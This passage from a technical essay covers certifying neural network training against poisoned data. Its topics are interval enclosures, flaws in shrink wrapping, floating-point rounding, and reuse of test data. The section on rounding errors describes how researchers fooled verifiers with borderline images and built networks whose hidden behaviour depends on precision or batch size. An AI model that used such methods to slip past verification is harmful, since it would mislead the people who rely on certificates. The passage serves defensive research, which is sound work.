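This bound is valid for any number of updates, but the chains of boxes that Sosnin and colleagues computed for the final layer of their retinal-scan network covered only about four to six updates. Their framework also allows polyhedral enclosures, which could preserve links between weights. The last-layer approach takes the features as given, so the certificate doesn't apply if the suspect data also trained the earlier layers. The model also can't learn anything that its existing features don't capture.

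Low-rank adapters allow more to change. They leave a weight matrix W fixed and add the product BA of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million. A QR step would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations and 34 GB, which is feasible. But adapting 64 such matrices takes 4.2 million trainable weights, which makes the full QR method impractical again.

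Adapters also bring back the flat directions, because B and A multiply each other as x and y do in the two-weight model. Doubling B and halving A doesn't change the output. A rank-8 adapter generally has 64 such directions, and weight decay still leaves 28 of them flat, since rotating both factors together changes neither the product nor the penalty. Fixing A and training only B removes these directions, but inside a deep network the loss remains non-convex and the bounds still have to pass through the later layers. The published tests of Abstract Gradient Training, FullCert and MIBP-Cert used small whole networks or ordinary dense layers, so they provide no evidence about long runs with adapters.

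### Tracking a few directions

A program could track the error accurately in 100 directions and enclose the rest of the error in a ball. For a million weights, storing those directions would take only 800 MB. This resembles the rigorous integration of delay equations and damped partial differential equations, where the equations suppress the error in most directions.

Training may not suppress the error outside the tracked directions. If each update enlarges this error by 0.1% and adds 10⁻⁶, including any error transferred from the tracked directions, it reaches about 22 after 10,000 updates. With a learning rate of 0.01, a single untracked direction with a curvature of −0.1 is enough to cause this growth. The program would therefore have to track every direction of significant negative curvature, and these directions change as the weights move. Proving that it has missed none requires a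 bound on the curvature in all the remaining directions, throughout the enclosure.

### Regions that map into themselves

A region that every update maps into itself, like the one in Tucker's proof for the Lorenz attractor, needs only one check to cover a run of any length. Finding such a region for a large network is surprisingly easy. Suppose training clips the gradient g to length at most G and uses weight decay μ, so that

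θ′ = (1 − aμ)θ − ag.

If the weights have length at most G/μ, their length after the next step is at most (1 − aμ)G/μ + aG, which equals G/μ. With G = 1 and μ = 0.1, weights that start inside a ball of radius 10 never leave it. This holds for any number of weights, any data and any activation function. But the ball also contains the model whose weights are all zero, which ignores its input, so the proof can't guarantee useful accuracy.

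A useful region has to be much smaller, for example a ball of radius r around a minimum. Let γ be the smallest curvature there, M a bound on how fast the curvature changes, and p the largest change that altered data can make to the average gradient. For a small enough learning rate, the ball maps into itself if

γr ≥ ½Mr² + p.

This can hold for some r only if γ² is at least 2Mp. With γ = 0.01 and M = 10, p can be at most 5 × 10⁻⁶. If every example's gradient has length at most 1, replacing one of N examples gives p = 2/N, so the proof needs at least 400,000 examples. With a million examples, a ball of radius 0.00023 is enough.

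These conditions exclude much of ordinary training. ReLU networks have no finite M, and at the edge of stability the learning rate is too high for this proof. The curvature must also be positive in every direction, but Cai and colleagues found negative curvature in every pretraining run they examined. Strong enough weight decay could make the curvature positive, but the small ball would still cover only the last phase of training, because the starting weights usually lie far outside it.

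## When does a chained guarantee become false rather than loose?

A false bound can look like an excellent result, whereas a loose one produces a visibly wide interval. If one enclosure in a chain is false, every later step is unproven. A later box may still contain the true weights, but only by luck, if overestimation widens it to cover points that an earlier step missed.

If each link independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, a chain of 10,000 links has only about a 37% chance of having no false links. A false certificate does less damage in a chain of certified regions. When a trainer certifies a new region around known weights for the same specification, a false certificate voids the guarantee only while the weights are in that region.

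### A flaw in the shrink wrapping theorem

Shrink wrapping absorbs a Taylor model's remainder into a slightly enlarged polynomial. Makino and Berz published a theorem to justify it in 2003 and again in 2005, but Bünger showed with two counterexamples in 2017 that the theorem is false.

Let f be the polynomial, B the square where both variables run from −1 to 1, and d the largest size of the remainder. The original method multiplied the values of f by a factor q. According to the theorem, the enlarged set q·f(B) contains every sum of a point in f(B) and a remainder of size at most d. The proof starts from a small square around the origin that lies inside f(B). Scaling moves the sides of this square outwards, and according to the proof, the boundary of f(B) must then move outwards at least as far. That is true of a box centred on the origin but can fail for a curved set.

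Bünger's first counterexample is

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ + 0.24x₁² − 0.99), with d = 0.0052.

The theorem's formula gives q = 2. At horizontal position u, the upper edge of f(B) has height 0.01 + 0.24u². Doubling every point also stretches this curve sideways, which flattens it to 0.02 + 0.12u². At u = 1, the edge drops from 0.25 to 0.14, so the doubled set misses part of the original even before we add the remainder.

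Bünger's second counterexample shows that the theorem can fail even without constant terms like the −0.99, which solvers normally remove first. It adds only α(x₁² − x₂²) to the second coordinate, and the theorem fails for every α between 0 and 1/4 and every positive d up to 1/20. With α = 0.1 and d = 0.005, the true set reaches a height of 1.005 at a point where the enlarged set stops at about 1.0046. The gap is too small to see in a plot of the whole set, but the next step would start from a set that omits part of the true set.

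The correction stretches the domain instead of the values, replacing q·f(B) with f(qB). Bünger's refined version gives each variable its own factor, and for the first counterexample these factors need to be only about 1.005 and 1.008. The program cannot compute the factors directly because they depend on certain derivative bounds, which must hold on a domain that the factors themselves determine. It therefore estimates the factors in up to three rounds, enlarges the estimate slightly, and then checks the condition rigorously.

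Bünger warns that RIOT, a solver that always uses the old version, may produce incorrect results, but reports no published enclosure that was wrong. RIOT gave the tightest bounds of the four programs Bünger compared on 2.75 years of the orbit of asteroid 1997 XF11, so comparing widths alone cannot show whether a method is better or unsound.

### Rounding errors in verified networks

Neural network verifiers usually analyze networks as if they computed with exact real numbers. In practice, networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 7 significant digits in single precision and 16 in double. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested how this difference affects MIPVerify, a verifier that is sound and complete in theory. They looked for images that a network misclassified even though MIPVerify had ruled this out. They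 tried 32 images from each of two datasets with five standard implementations of the same network layers, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. For an implementation that trades accuracy for speed, they succeeded in 32 of 64.

MIPVerify could only just certify these borderline images. CROWN, an incomplete verifier with looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but none of the borderline versions. Loose bounds therefore give some accidental protection against rounding errors, which are most dangerous where bounds are tightest. In a chain of enclosures, bounds are tightest in the first few updates, when the box is hardly wider than a point, and in methods that solve each update exactly. Sosnin and colleagues computed their exact windows with Gurobi, the same solver that MIPVerify uses. According to Jia and Rinard, solvers of this type work directly in floating point,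 without modelling real arithmetic exactly.

No fixed safety margin is safe for every network, because a network's weights can magnify a rounding error to almost any size. A guarantee can still be false even if one verifies a network for pixel changes of up to 0.1 and claims robustness only up to 0.09999. When Jia and Rinard chose the weights themselves, they defeated CROWN as well.

Even if a verifier rounds carefully, its bounds can be false for the deployed network, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the operations. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that intervals computed with outward rounding always contain the exact real result but may not contain the result that a deployed network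 computes in a different order.

Szász and colleagues then tested ten verifier set-ups on networks with hidden behaviour that only certain hardware or software settings trigger. Each set-up missed it in at least two of the four tests. One network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same GPU when the batch size increased from 1 to 10. The researchers built these networks to deceive verifiers, and an ordinary network would change far less. But a proof that doesn't account for numerical precision and the order of operations can't rule out such behaviour in a network from an untrusted source.

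### Sound rounding over a whole run

Rounding can also push weights out of a certified region. In the two-weight model, clipping held both weights at 1.2, the upper end of their intervals. The nearest single-precision number is about 1.20000005, and the nearest number in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware, is about 1.203. Both lie outside the region. The trainer has to clip to the largest representable number inside the region, after any conversion to lower precision.

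A chain of enclosures needs outward rounding in the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. Sosnin and colleagues' published update rules do not specify a rounding direction, and deep learning libraries normally round to the nearest number.

Parallel hardware makes it harder to keep an interval program sound. A GPU splits a long sum among many processors and may combine the partial results in a different order each time. If the trainer forces a fixed order, which usually slows training, an interval program that follows the same order, precision and rounding rules is sound for the actual run. Without a fixed order, the program would have to find the worst result over all orders, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. If so, no efficient general method exists.

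A cruder bound from numerical analysis holds for every order of addition. If each addition has a relative error of at most u, the error in adding n numbers is at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values. The table applies this bound to a sum of 4,096 numbers.

| Format | Relative error per addition | Error bound, relative to the sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
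| Single precision | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00024 |
| Half precision | 0.00049 | 2 (vacuous) |
| bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 16 (vacuous) |

The last two rows matter less than they seem to, because hardware usually multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in 32 bits. But the bound covers only plain sums. Faster algorithms that rearrange the calculation, including the one that did worst in Jia and Rinard's tests, need their own analysis.

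If each update adds a rounding error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ and later updates don't amplify it, the total error after 10,000 updates is only 0.0006. The total is larger when the box grows, as in the momentum example, because the earlier errors grow with it.

Jia and Rinard suggest a way to remove the dependence on order. If every weight and activation is a multiple of some fixed step, every exact product and sum is a multiple of a known unit. As long as the floating-point error stays below half that unit, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. Using this in training would also require rounding each updated weight to a multiple of the step, and the enclosure would have to include that change.

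### Training runs that break the assumptions

The certificates of Sosnin and colleagues require the same starting weights, data order and training settings in every run, and ordinary engineering choices can break this condition without anyone noticing.

The certificate for removal assumes that deleting an example makes its batch smaller, but many data loaders fill the gap with the next example. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples in batches of 100, and the first example is deleted at a user's request. The first 99 batches each lose their first example and gain the first example of the next batch, while the last batch ends up one short. A certificate for one removal doesn't cover this run. The bound for replaced data would cover the first 99 batches, because it allows n replacements in every batch, but the short last batch would need separate treatment.

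Preprocessing can spread a change to one example across the whole dataset. In their experiment on handwritten digits, Sosnin and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce each image to 32 features, which the method derives from all the images together. This was sound because the adversary could alter only labels. If the adversary could also alter pixels, one changed image would affect the features of every other image. Batch normalisation similarly spreads a change to one example across its batch, because it rescales each example using averages over the batch.

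Altered data must also not affect the learning rate, the batch size or the number of updates. Early stopping violates this condition. If a developer stops training when validation accuracy no longer improves, altered training data can change the weights, which can change the accuracy and therefore when training stops. A valid certificate would have to cover the box at every update where the run might stop.

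For replaced data, the certificate also requires training to clip each component of the gradient separately. Private training usually limits the gradient's length instead. With a limit of 1, clipping each component turns the gradient (3, 4) into (1, 1), while limiting the length turns it into (0.6, 0.8).

The limit n counts examples, not contributors, so a website that supplies 500 examples uses 500 of the allowance. The per-batch bound can sometimes cover more than n altered examples in total. Sosnin and colleagues point out that if the adversary doesn't know the order of the data and the altered examples are spread evenly, one can bound the number in each batch statistically. If 1% of a million examples are altered and the batches hold 10,000 each, a batch contains 100 altered examples on average and very rarely more than 150. A bound computed with n = 150 then holds with high probability,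 although 10,000 examples are altered in total.

### Test data that influenced the model

The Hoeffding margin described earlier assumes that the test examples had no influence on the region being tested. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that they use an evaluation set held out from training. But their printed algorithm uses the same dataset to train and to search for a region, and they describe no fresh sample for the final certificate. If the experiments followed that algorithm, the certificates hold for the examples used but are unproved for new inputs. A network can classify all of its 1,000 training examples correctly but only 85% of new ones, and the Hoeffding margin doesn't cover that gap because it accounts only for sampling error.

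Holding the examples out of training is not enough if the search for a region still uses them. The search enlarges the box until it only just passes on those examples, so the box partly overfits to them. Testing the boxes on fresh examples fixes this and requires only some extra data. In the photograph experiments, the search ran for 200 iterations and saved a box every second iteration, giving up to 100 boxes per task. Testing all of them on 1,000 fresh examples would require a margin of 6.2 points, instead of 3.9 for a single box. The fresh examples must be drawn at random. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues rule out choosing them by a heuristic, such as taking the hardest ones.

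Using one test set for many successive updates causes a similar problem. Suppose a trainer has 1,000 yes-or-no test questions and 1,000 models that guess at random. The trainer reverses the answers of every model that scores below 50%, then lets all the models vote. The vote scores about 79% on the test questions but only 50% on new ones. Even after subtracting the 7-point margin for 1,000 certificates, the trainer would certify an accuracy of 72%. That margin is only guaranteed to hold if the trainer chose all the models before seeing any results.

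A trainer who learns only whether each update passed gets less information from the test set. Twenty pass-or-fail results can form about a million different sequences, and each could have led to a different model. With 1,000 test examples, a margin that covers all these models is 9.2 points, compared with 5.5 for twenty models fixed in advance. But each further test doubles the number of sequences, and after 1,000 tests the margin would be about 59 points. A long run therefore needs fresh test data at intervals.

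### Checking every link separately

A separate program can check a chain without trusting the program that built it, as *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* proposes for differential equations. The training program can compute the boxes by any method, and it stores the box after each update. The checker then confirms that each update moves every point of one box into the next. It can run slowly, using high precision and outward rounding, and check many updates in parallel. For a million weights and 10,000 updates, the boxes take about 160 GB of storage.

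Stored boxes also reduce the work needed for repairs. If one link fails, the earlier ones remain valid. The trainer enlarges the faulty box and recomputes from there until a new box fits inside the stored one for the same update. The old links are valid again from that point on.

The checker may itself have errors, so the strongest approach is to prove it correct in a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* presents a complete integrator proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle, and uses it to certify the numerical computations in Tucker's proof, but not the normal form argument near the origin. An attempt to formalise the original shrink wrapping theorem would have failed at the claim about the moving boundary, because that claim is false.

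Zhang and Yap prove on paper that their solver always finishes with correct bounds, but their analysis assumes exact real arithmetic. They note that the methods depend only on interval bounds, so an implementation can be fully rigorous if its programmer gets the rounding right.

Machine-checked proofs of software used to take too much work for most projects. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Language models can now write some proofs of this kind, which reduces the work. A program that checks one link at a time is a promising candidate for a machine-checked proof because both the program and the statement of what it must guarantee can be short. A proof assistant cannot detect that someone shuffled the batches or reused the test examples, so the trainer also has to record the data order, the settings and the examples behind each certificate.
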